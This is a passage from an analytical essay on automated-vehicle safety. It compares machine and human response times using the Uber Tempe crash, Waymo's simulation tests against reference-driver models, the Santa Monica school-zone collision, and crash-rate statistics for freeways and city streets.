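Adaptive cruise control, a form of driver assistance, holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead. *openACC* (2020) gives field measurements for 11 production cars, including a Tesla Model 3, a BMW X5 and a Ford S-Max. Their shortest response times ranged from 1.6 to 2.6 seconds, about the same as a human driver's or longer.

The measurements come from ordinary freeway driving in cars that are now at least six years old, and a system may react gently to a small change in speed for comfort. They don't cover automatic emergency braking, which is a separate function. But they do show that a computer controlling the brakes is not necessarily quicker than a person.

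In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a car using Autoware followed another vehicle from a standstill in 120 runs. It moved off a median of 2.0 seconds after the leader, then kept a gap of at least 5.5 seconds and never hit the leader. Half a second of computing can't account for a two-second delay, so most of the delay probably comes from how cautiously the developers set up the system.

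### The cost of braking for nothing

A sensor can register a faint signal long before the software has good reason to brake. Suppose a system checks for emergencies ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. If it braked at every alarm, it would brake needlessly about every three hours. If it waited for two alarms in a row, and errors in successive checks were independent, it would brake needlessly about once in 32 years of continuous driving, but it would react to real emergencies a tenth of a second later. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a cloud of steam that looks solid in one scan will probably look solid in the next. The system may therefore have to wait longer or compare several sensors.

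Human drivers, like automated systems, trade quick responses against accuracy. In the models that Bontje and colleagues review, a driver who waits for more evidence responds more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. High speed makes both late braking and unnecessary braking more dangerous, so a developer can't make a system safe for freeways simply by having it brake on weaker evidence.

### The Tempe crash

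Uber's self-driving unit built this kind of delay into its test cars. In March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software made of her |
| --- | --- | --- |
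| 5.6 | 44 mph | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | An unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | A vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | A vehicle travelling in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | A bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | A bicycle travelling in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane |
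| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle in the car's path: an emergency |

The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian at roughly 110 metres. The car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and even a driver with Schoettle's human response time of 1.6 seconds could have stopped from the car's speed in about 58 metres. But the software discarded the record of where she had been each time it changed her classification, so it couldn't tell that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

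When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Other drivers had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though not necessarily because of sudden braking. After that second, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched that off while it was driving.

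The one-second delay was a bad choice, but removing it would not have slowed the car much before impact, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 mph or more, instead of 39. The car lost more time in the four seconds before that, when it had detected her but misclassified her. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software, which keeps an object's history when its classification changes, would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

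The operator responded late because she was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer just before the car struck. That delay of about one second is an ordinary human response time. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

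### Which machines are faster

The first of the argument's four claims, that machines respond faster than people, is most likely to hold when the person is looking elsewhere and the machine interprets the scene correctly. The Autoware vehicle would probably respond about half a second sooner than an attentive driver when a car one second ahead brakes hard at 70 mph, but no sooner at 25 mph. The production cruise controls were no faster than people in ordinary following, and some of the large research models take longer to produce a plan than an attentive driver takes to start braking.

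A response time of half a second is plausible but unconfirmed for the driverless taxis now carrying passengers. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* reports how many simulated crashes its system avoided compared with an attentive human, but not the system's response time. The system may have avoided crashes because it braked quickly, had longer-range sensors or better predicted what the other driver would do.

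## Tests and reconstructed crashes

A test of a whole driving system measures whether the car avoids a crash, so the result depends on sensing, prediction and the choice of manoeuvre as well as response time. Waymo runs its software through thousands of sudden conflicts in simulation and compares the outcomes with those of a simulated human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as Waymo used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

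### How the tests work

In every scenario, Waymo's car is in the responder role, meaning it has to respond when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. Human drivers will keep causing such conflicts however well an automated car drives, and crash records show what these conflicts look like. Other parts of Waymo's safety process cover sensor failures and mistakes that only a machine would make.

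Engineers first list combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres, road layouts and traffic controls. They discard any that can't produce a conflict or that fall outside the operational design domain, and add complications such as a low sun or a parked truck blocking the view. They check the list against national crash databases and recordings of crashes and near-crashes, which also supply realistic speeds. They also add any new kinds of conflict that test cars encounter on the road.

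Most scenarios start on a closed track. Drivers act out the conflict at a safe distance while a Waymo car's sensors record it, and mannequins replace pedestrians when the scene is too dangerous for people. Engineers can then change the other car's position or speed in the recording to turn a safe pass into a near-collision. For scenes too dangerous to stage, including fast ones, they simulate the sensor data as well. The simulator runs each part of the driving software more slowly than it runs 95% of the time on the road, so the simulated car should respond a little later than a real one usually would. As a check, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with soft mannequins that the car can hit, and the simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does.

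The human driver in the comparison is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Its response time comes from the method of Engström and colleagues, in which people respond sooner when a danger becomes obvious sooner. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues based its braking and steering on recorded near-crashes. It reaches full braking, 8.3 m/s², in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo simulates NIEON three times in each scenario, once braking in a straight line, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. NIEON is therefore a harder standard to beat than the average driver, who has to pick one response without knowing how it will end and sometimes looks away.

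Waymo counts all collisions and, separately, those likely enough to cause serious injury. The threshold is a 5% risk in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. To pass, the system must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across from the side. It must also do so for all vehicle scenarios together and for all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios together, so a good result with cars can't make up for a bad one with cyclists. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening NIEON's response time, and it uses a quicker NIEON for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

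### Results on city streets

Waymo's system passed the San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation, which used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions the system or NIEON had, and Waymo (2022) described the system's performance only as "comparable or better", so it may have done much better than NIEON or barely matched it. The speed limit in this service area was at most 30 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Waymo's older service area around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Neither area included freeways.

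Kusano and colleagues also checked how complete their set of scenarios was. When a test driver takes over on the road, Waymo simulates what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo's car was in the responder role in 419 of the simulated collisions, and 106 of those, a quarter, matched nothing in the database. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't thought of, even though pulling out is common and Waymo had been developing these tests for about six years. These 46 are edge cases in Koopman's sense, and they occurred in slow traffic.

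Braking sooner didn't always improve the score. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, an older version of the software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians. A newer version braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions. It still passed the test, and Waymo didn't change it because the company considered the new behaviour more cautious.

The way Waymo selects scenarios makes this mainly a test of reactions. Engineers vary NIEON's response time and check whether its failure rate changes. If the rate barely changes for a group of scenarios, they add more until it does. They have no reason to add scenes that an attentive person would handle easily, because those wouldn't distinguish a fast human from a slow one. A police officer waving traffic past a stop sign is one such scene, though it may be hard for a machine.

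The tests do require some interpretation. For San Francisco, Waymo added pedestrians who suddenly break away from a crowd, and scooter riders who leave a crosswalk and cut into the car's path. The software has to recognise them and predict where they will go. But the right response is always to avoid contact, and the car never has to work out whose instructions to follow. Waymo chose the scenarios, built the simulator and set the human model's response time, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

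A freeway version of the test would also have to account for the risk that traffic with no part in the original conflict hits the car after an emergency stop or swerve. Kusano and colleagues don't try to estimate that risk. Ignoring it may be tolerable on a 30 mph street, but many freeway drivers follow less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, so the best way to avoid the first crash could cause another.

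### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues started from real crashes, which gave Waymo less freedom to choose the scenarios. They requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use its work or why, reconstructed 91 of them. Scanlon and colleagues then excluded heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and freeway ramps, among other things. In the 72 crashes that remained, they replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system, which gave 91 simulations.

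In 52 of these, the system replaced the road user who had started the conflict by doing something surprising, and it avoided every crash, mostly by obeying traffic rules and leaving enough room. In the other 39, it replaced the road user who had to respond. In three of those, another vehicle hit it from behind whatever it did. In 20, it avoided the crash without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car that was edging out to turn. The remaining 16 were emergencies, and Scanlon and colleagues also ran NIEON in them.

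| Type of emergency | Number | Avoided by NIEON | Avoided by Waymo's system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (75%) |

Counting both avoided crashes and softer impacts, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury in the 16 emergencies by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Waymo's system avoided two more crashes than NIEON, a small lead that Scanlon and colleagues attribute mainly to earlier responses. In all six crashes that NIEON did not avoid, another driver had turned left across its path. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the collision.

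This is decent evidence that Waymo's system responds faster than an attentive person when someone turns across its path. It is unclear whether responding faster helps more at higher speeds, because Scanlon and colleagues split the results by crash type, not speed. The simulations also included hardly any surrounding traffic, which made swerving easier for both the system and the person.

Fast reactions account for only a small part of the result. Waymo's system avoided 32 of the 36 crashes that a responder could have avoided. It avoided 20 of those 32 before they became emergencies, and NIEON's slower responses would have been enough to avoid another 10. The system avoided the remaining two because it reacted faster than an attentive human.

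NIEON takes over at the speed Waymo's system was driving, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been going slower. In one of the 16 emergencies, the real driver had been travelling just under the speed limit, while Waymo's car was at the limit. NIEON took over at the higher speed, failed to brake in time, and had a slightly higher injury risk than in the real crash.

Both studies are dated because they cover software from 2022. Waymo has also widened its approval process. Waymo (2025) argues that no single method can establish safety, and therefore lists twelve criteria that a system must meet before deployment. In testimony to the US Senate, Waymo described twelve methods, including simulation, real-world driving and closed-course tests.

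### The child in Santa Monica

A Waymo taxi in Santa Monica braked hard but still hit a child, and the main dispute was over its speed before braking. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned left into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl had minor injuries.

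Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives impact speeds of just under 6 mph for the taxi and about 14 mph for an attentive human, which imply a small difference in response time. At 8.3 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about 3 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1 metre. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in a quarter of a second. If Waymo's model human responded in 0.63 seconds, the minimum in the formula of Engström and colleagues, the taxi responded in about 0.4. This is a rough inference from the company's own numbers, but it fits the half second that Schoettle assumed.

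A driver could have gained more than a quarter of a second by slowing down beforehand. Full braking from 15 mph takes 2.7 metres, less than the taxi used to slow from 17 to 6 mph, so at 15 mph it would have stopped just short of the child. A human with a response time of 0.63 seconds would have stopped short of the child from 12 mph. These calculations assume the child would have been in the same place, which is uncertain because a slower car would have arrived later.

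Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful human would have driven differently. He considers models like NIEON useful, but not enough on their own to show that a driver was careful. He sees a child stepping out between vehicles at school drop-off as an ordinary event that a competent driver prepares for. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the investigation. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video and show what the child was doing before she emerged.

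The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* argues that a human would probably have hit the child too, and that 17 mph was well below the limit. Many parents drive past schools faster than that. But the taxi may have been accelerating after its turn, in which case 17 mph is not evidence of caution. NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, doesn't resolve the question.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD could address part of Koopman's objection. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas ReD continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend, chooses its own manoeuvre, and can slow down in anticipation of a conflict. Nobody has to mark by hand when the surprise began, so Waymo could run ReD on thousands of scenarios. *Active inference as a unified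 model of collision avoidance behavior*, which appears to describe the same research, reports tests in three very different scenarios.

Running ReD on the Santa Monica crash from the moment the taxi turned into the street would give a fairer comparison than Waymo's original estimate. The result would still depend on how much caution the model's developers expect of a competent driver near a school.

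### Tests at freeway speeds

Freeway conflicts are harder to stage. Kusano and colleagues point out that the soft dummy vehicles used on test tracks have a limited top speed and can't move sideways quickly enough for some scenarios. A freeway programme, especially for heavy trucks, would therefore rely more on synthetic sensor data, and its results would be only as good as the simulated sensors. eWeek reported that Waymo used closed courses and extensive simulation to prepare for rare events, such as complex merges, before it opened freeways to the public. That is evidence of preparation, but to test the argument about freeways, Waymo would need to publish scores against NIEON or ReD at both 65 and 25 mph.

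Regulators already use a reference driver at freeway speeds. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without a human watching the road. An amendment raised the maximum speed it covers from 60 km/h (37 mph) to 130 km/h (81 mph). When another car cuts in, the regulation's reference driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

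Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed times like these because they don't depend on how suddenly a conflict develops. The standard is therefore most lenient in sudden emergencies, where a machine's fast reactions should matter most. In a very sudden cut-in, a system could respond roughly half a second later than the attentive person in Engström and colleagues' formula and still match the regulation's driver. At 81 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in that time.

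The US rule on automatic emergency braking requires ordinary new cars to pass set tests, and doesn't use a model driver. The version NHTSA issued in 2024 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph. It also requires the car to brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Once most cars meet such a rule, a driverless car's advantage over them in simple braking emergencies should shrink.

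In the tests with a vehicle ahead, that vehicle is stopped, moving slowly or braking, so the correct response is known in advance. The rule also includes two tests in which the car must not brake hard, one as it drives over a steel plate and one as it passes between two parked cars. These check whether a system can tell a harmless object from a dangerous one, though manufacturers can prepare for both scenes beforehand. A freeway construction zone can combine cones, workers and old lane markings in ways that no manufacturer has rehearsed.

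## Crash statistics

Crash records include crashes in situations that engineers didn't think to test. They could also show whether automated vehicles' safety advantage over human drivers is larger on freeways or on low-speed streets, if researchers count miles and crashes separately for each.

### Human drivers on freeways and streets

Mile for mile, Americans drive much more safely on freeways than on other roads. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates as a benchmark for automated vehicles. They work for Waymo, but their data are public. They cite federal figures showing that the 2023 death rate per mile was 2.7 times as high on surface streets, meaning all roads other than freeways, as on freeways. They calculated their own rates from police reports and traffic estimates for Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix, and the area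 from San Francisco to San Jose. In all five areas, passenger vehicles had more crashes per mile on surface streets than on freeways, with 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes and 1.2 to 5.3 times as many fatal crashes.

The difference in injury crash risk between freeways and low-speed streets is much smaller per hour of driving than per mile. A car at 65 mph covers 2.6 times as many miles in an hour as a car at 25 mph, so the risk per hour is roughly similar on both kinds of road.

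Where human drivers crash less often, an automated driver has fewer crashes to prevent. Phoenix drivers have about 0.7 injury crashes per million freeway miles, so even a perfect automated driver would prevent only seven in ten million miles. The rate in Atlanta is 2.4, so the choice of comparison matters. Scanlon and colleagues point out that an automated fleet in Phoenix could have over three times the local rate of fatal freeway crashes and still look as safe as Atlanta's drivers.

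Crash types help test the argument's third claim, that freeway hazards are mostly matters of reaction. Rear-end crashes made up 45 to 53% of the freeway crashes that police recorded, and sideways contact between vehicles, as in a bad lane change, another 20 to 35%. A quicker response could plausibly help in many of these. Among fatal freeway crashes, only 9 to 23% were rear-end crashes, while 21 to 26% involved a single vehicle, 9 to 21% a pedestrian, and 5 to 11% vehicles travelling in opposite directions.

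When a car runs off a freeway without another vehicle being involved, the driver is often speeding, drunk or sleepy. Sober, steady driving would prevent more of these crashes than fast reflexes would. Pedestrians and oncoming cars don't belong on a freeway, so encountering one is unusual, and it also requires a fast reaction. The third claim therefore fits everyday freeway crashes better than fatal ones.

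### How much better sensing could prevent

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimated how many crashes would remain if every car drove itself but took the same risks as people do. Its researchers sorted more than 5,000 police-reported crashes from a federal survey by cause, such as errors in perception, decisions or execution, or an incapacitated driver. *The Key to Self-Driving Safety* (Flannery, 2020) reports their finding that better perception would prevent only about a third of the crashes. To prevent the rest, the cars would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

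Driverless cars do not have to take the risks that human drivers take. Waymo, for example, designs its cars to follow the speed limit. The one-third figure is therefore a poor forecast of how many crashes driverless cars will prevent, and is more useful as a rough guide to how many sensing and alertness alone can prevent. A fleet that prevents far more than a third of crashes is probably also driving more cautiously than people do. The comparison is loose because robotaxis share the road with human drivers and can also prevent crashes by responding to other people's bad decisions.

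### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. That works out to about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.

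The comparison counts every crash in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records, with two adjustments that favour Waymo. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Those areas have more crashes, and the weighting raised the human injury rate by 29% in data up to July 2024, according to Waymo's data notes (2025).

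Both adjustments are reasonable, and injury crashes would still be lower without them. The reduction would be about 77% instead of 82% without the weighting, and about 66% without either adjustment. The serious-injury and airbag figures have no reporting correction.

The human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so it analyses only surface streets and plans to report freeways and surface streets separately later. It doesn't specify whether the 271.3 million miles and the crash counts include the freeway trips it has sold since November 2025. The 2025 data notes predate those trips and give miles by location but not by road type.

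If the total includes freeway miles, the reported reduction is slightly too large, because human drivers crash less on freeways than the benchmark assumes. For example, if a tenth of the miles were on freeways, and human drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile there, the reduction would be about 81% instead of 82%. This uncertainty hardly affects Waymo's overall record, but these numbers are not enough to calculate a freeway crash rate.

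Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes is more informative.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Drawn into a crash that others began | 55 | 23 | 59% |
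| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half (389) of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were intersection crashes, and freeways have no intersections. Waymo's lead is smallest in rear-end crashes, the most common kind on freeways.

If Waymo's cars reduced each type of crash by the same percentage on freeways as on streets, compared with human drivers, their overall reduction would be smaller on freeways. The midpoints of the ranges that Scanlon and colleagues give for freeway crashes yield a reduction of about 63%. This figure is rough because it applies reductions in injury crashes to a mix of crashes of all severities. It is still a problem for the argument, because an automated car would need a larger reduction in high-speed rear-end crashes just to match its overall reduction on streets. That is possible, since people seem to respond more slowly to a braking car at 70 mph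 than at 25 mph.

The street results may not carry over to freeways. Jang (2026) makes this point about insurance pricing in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. A fleet faces different risks when it enters a new operating domain, and each software release can change how the cars drive. Jang's model therefore gives more weight to experience from similar places. City streets are a poor match for freeways by that standard.

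Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. This exclusion would also matter more on freeways. If a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and the drivers behind it hit each other, the crash isn't counted unless one of them also hits the stopped car.

### Independent checks

IIHS researchers tested Waymo's street record with a different method. Companies must report even very minor contacts to NHTSA, but many drivers never report a dented bumper to anyone. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for this by reading the descriptions of crashes involving all companies' automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each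 one to the police.

The analysis started with 977 separate incidents and excluded those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't really crashes. It classified 159 of the remaining 736, or 22%, as definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on the same cities' surface streets. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

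Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two reportable crashes there.

Teoh and colleagues also separated the two-vehicle crashes in which Waymo's cars rear-ended someone (2) from those in which another driver rear-ended them (13). Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the statistical range for the second figure runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Waymo's lead in rear-end crashes looks small because most of those that remain happen when other drivers fail to stop, which a Waymo car's fast reactions do little to prevent.

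The study has weaknesses. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although the three researchers usually settled a case only when at least two agreed, and they counted every "maybe" against the automated cars. Waymo supplied the mileage data. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. The human figures also include roads with limits above 45 mph. Teoh and colleagues excluded interstates and other freeways because driverless Waymos didn't use them at the time. Those roads accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

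Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares rear-end crashes without using mileage, so the study can include companies that don't publish it. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times other drivers hit a vehicle from behind as a proxy for the distance it drove, because more driving gives others more chances to hit it. Dividing the number of times a group of vehicles rear-ended others by the number of times they were rear-ended gives a rough measure of how prone they are to hitting others. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck.

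Jang found that from 2021 to 2024, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them, a ratio of 0.121 with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.23. The count covers crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but there were so few crashes that the range runs from 0 to 0.45.

The ratio can't show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less overall than human drivers do. If a fleet doubled both the number of cars it hit and the number of times others hit it, the ratio would stay the same. The method is also valid only if the cars don't provoke other drivers into hitting them. A car that often brakes abruptly would be hit more often, and its ratio would look better. Jang checked for this bias by comparing how often automated and human-driven vehicles were stationary when they were rear-ended. Automated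 vehicles were stationary in 52% of cases and human-driven vehicles in 65%, and Jang sees no sign of the bias. That check is weak, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when somebody hits it.

The mileage in the IIHS study provides a better test. If Waymo's cars provoked many rear-end crashes, other drivers should hit them more often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, but they seem to hit them less often. The ratio may therefore slightly understate Waymo's lead over human drivers. It might still hide a real problem on freeways, where an unnecessary stop is more dangerous.

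Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written descriptions of crashes, but it was unreliable about who hit whom. The damage records showed the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, and the model classified only seven of them that way, perhaps because companies describe their own crashes favourably. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the damage records. The written descriptions do indicate, consistent with Waymo's figures, that turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a much smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

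### Crash rates on freeways

Waymo hasn't published a freeway crash rate. Calculating a rate for a driverless truck fleet requires the fleet's mileage as well as the federal crash reports. Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, and that no federal rule requires them to.

The reports Teoh and colleagues studied contain only 16 crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph, including those with a human supervisor aboard. Seven of the 16 (44%) were definitely or possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. None of the seven involved a driverless car from Waymo or Cruise. Sixteen crashes are too few to support strong conclusions, but the higher share is expected from physics, since faster crashes are more likely to be serious.

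Highway driver assistance has been used for far more freeway miles, but the human driver shares the task. If the system misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded. If the driver stops paying attention because the system usually works, the system may have partly caused a crash for which the human was responsible. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes both boredom and misplaced trust as risks of these systems. A crash rate for driver assistance therefore measures how the driver and system perform together, not how the system would perform alone.

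Comparing crash rates across different kinds of road can also make driver assistance look much safer than it is. Suppose people use a system only on freeways and it prevents no crashes. Human injury-crash rates are 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, so comparing the system with street driving would make it appear to cut injury crashes by 41 to 64%. Comparing it with the average for all roads would exaggerate less, but would still count the freeway's lower crash rate as a benefit of the system.

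### Why a low crash rate doesn't isolate fast reactions

Waymo's cars have no drunk or sleeping drivers, and they are designed to keep to the speed limit. Any of these could lower a car's crash rate even if it reacted no faster than an ordinary human driver. For example, Waymo's cars have almost no single-vehicle crashes, and many crashes of that kind involve no sudden hazard. Waymo's system also avoided most of the simulated fatal crashes from Chandler before any emergency arose.

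Following distance could explain a low rate of rear-end crashes, even though these crashes look like the clearest case for fast reactions. A fleet that always stayed two seconds behind the car ahead would rarely rear-end anybody, even with human reflexes. Crash reports don't record how far behind the other vehicle the car was following or how soon it began to brake.

Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Goodall estimated that sober, rested, attentive and cautious people crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 73%. This figure is only approximate, because Goodall's estimate is national and wasn't specific to injury crashes on city streets. The reduction is still large, but quick braking is only one possible cause of it.

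The age of the cars used for comparison seems to matter little. Newer cars have better safety equipment, often including automatic emergency braking, so they are a fairer comparison for a robotaxi. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, with a separate benchmark for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than the newer cars. For property damage claims, the reductions were 88% and 86%.

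Crashes of driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. A human-driven car always has somebody in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. In Jang's sample, 28% of the driverless vehicles' more severe crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% among occupied driverless vehicles, so empty cars explain about 42% of that gap. Empty cars affect how often a crash causes an injury, but not how often the cars crash. Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

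### How many freeway miles it would take

Serious crashes are rare, so a fleet needs many miles before a low count means anything. Suppose that a machine's true crash rate is a fraction r of the human rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the fleet must drive far enough for human drivers to have had about this many crashes:

[(1.96 + 0.84√r) / (1 − r)]²

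The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The formula closely reproduces Scanlon and colleagues' figures for fatal crashes.

The number of miles depends on how often people have serious crashes on freeways. Waymo's human benchmark for streets is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If the freeway rate is about half that, as is roughly true for injury crashes in general, human drivers would have about 0.1 such crashes per million freeway miles. The same assumption gives 0.05 for Phoenix, where the street benchmark is 0.10.

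| True reduction in serious crashes | Crashes expected with human drivers | Miles needed at 0.1 per million | Miles needed at 0.05 per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5 | 50 million | 100 million |
| 75% | 10 | 100 million | 200 million |
| 50% | 26 | 260 million | 520 million |
| 25% | 116 | 1.2 billion | 2.3 billion |

If Waymo's cars did as well on freeways as on streets, 50 to 100 million freeway miles would probably be enough. With so few crashes, the formula is only approximate, and one or two bad crashes could change the result. Demonstrating a reduction in deaths alone would take far more driving. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that a fleet would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles to demonstrate a 75% reduction in fatal crashes, and 8.4 to 21.4 billion for a 25% reduction.

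In the insurance paper, Jang puts Waymo's total in its four older cities at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. By June 2026 the total was 262.7 million, an increase of about 15 million miles a month. At that pace, Waymo would need more than five years to drive 100 million freeway miles if a tenth of new miles were on freeways, and less than two years if a third were. The fleet is growing, so both estimates are probably too high.

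Data on milder crashes would show sooner whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers have 0.36 to 1.03 freeway crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, depending on the city, so a fleet could demonstrate a 75% reduction within about 10 to 28 million miles. But the mix of crash types changes with severity, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that a good record in minor crashes may not predict the record in severe ones. On a freeway, a fleet could prevent most rear-end collisions and still respond poorly to a pedestrian or a wrong-way driver.

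Testing whether automated vehicles improve on human drivers by more on freeways than on streets takes even more driving. A fleet could show that it has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on freeways within about 3 to 11 million miles. To show that the reduction was 90%, and so larger than the 82% on streets, it would need roughly 80 to 270 million miles. Crash counts would also miss mistakes that hurt nobody, such as driving into a closed freeway construction zone.

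## Incident reports from low-speed streets

Recall filings, investigators' accounts and city records describe some of the mistakes that crash counts miss. Many of these mistakes happen in slow traffic, when the car has plenty of time and quicker reactions wouldn't help. An incident report shows that a failure occurred but seldom shows how common it is, because nobody files a report when a car handles the same scene correctly.

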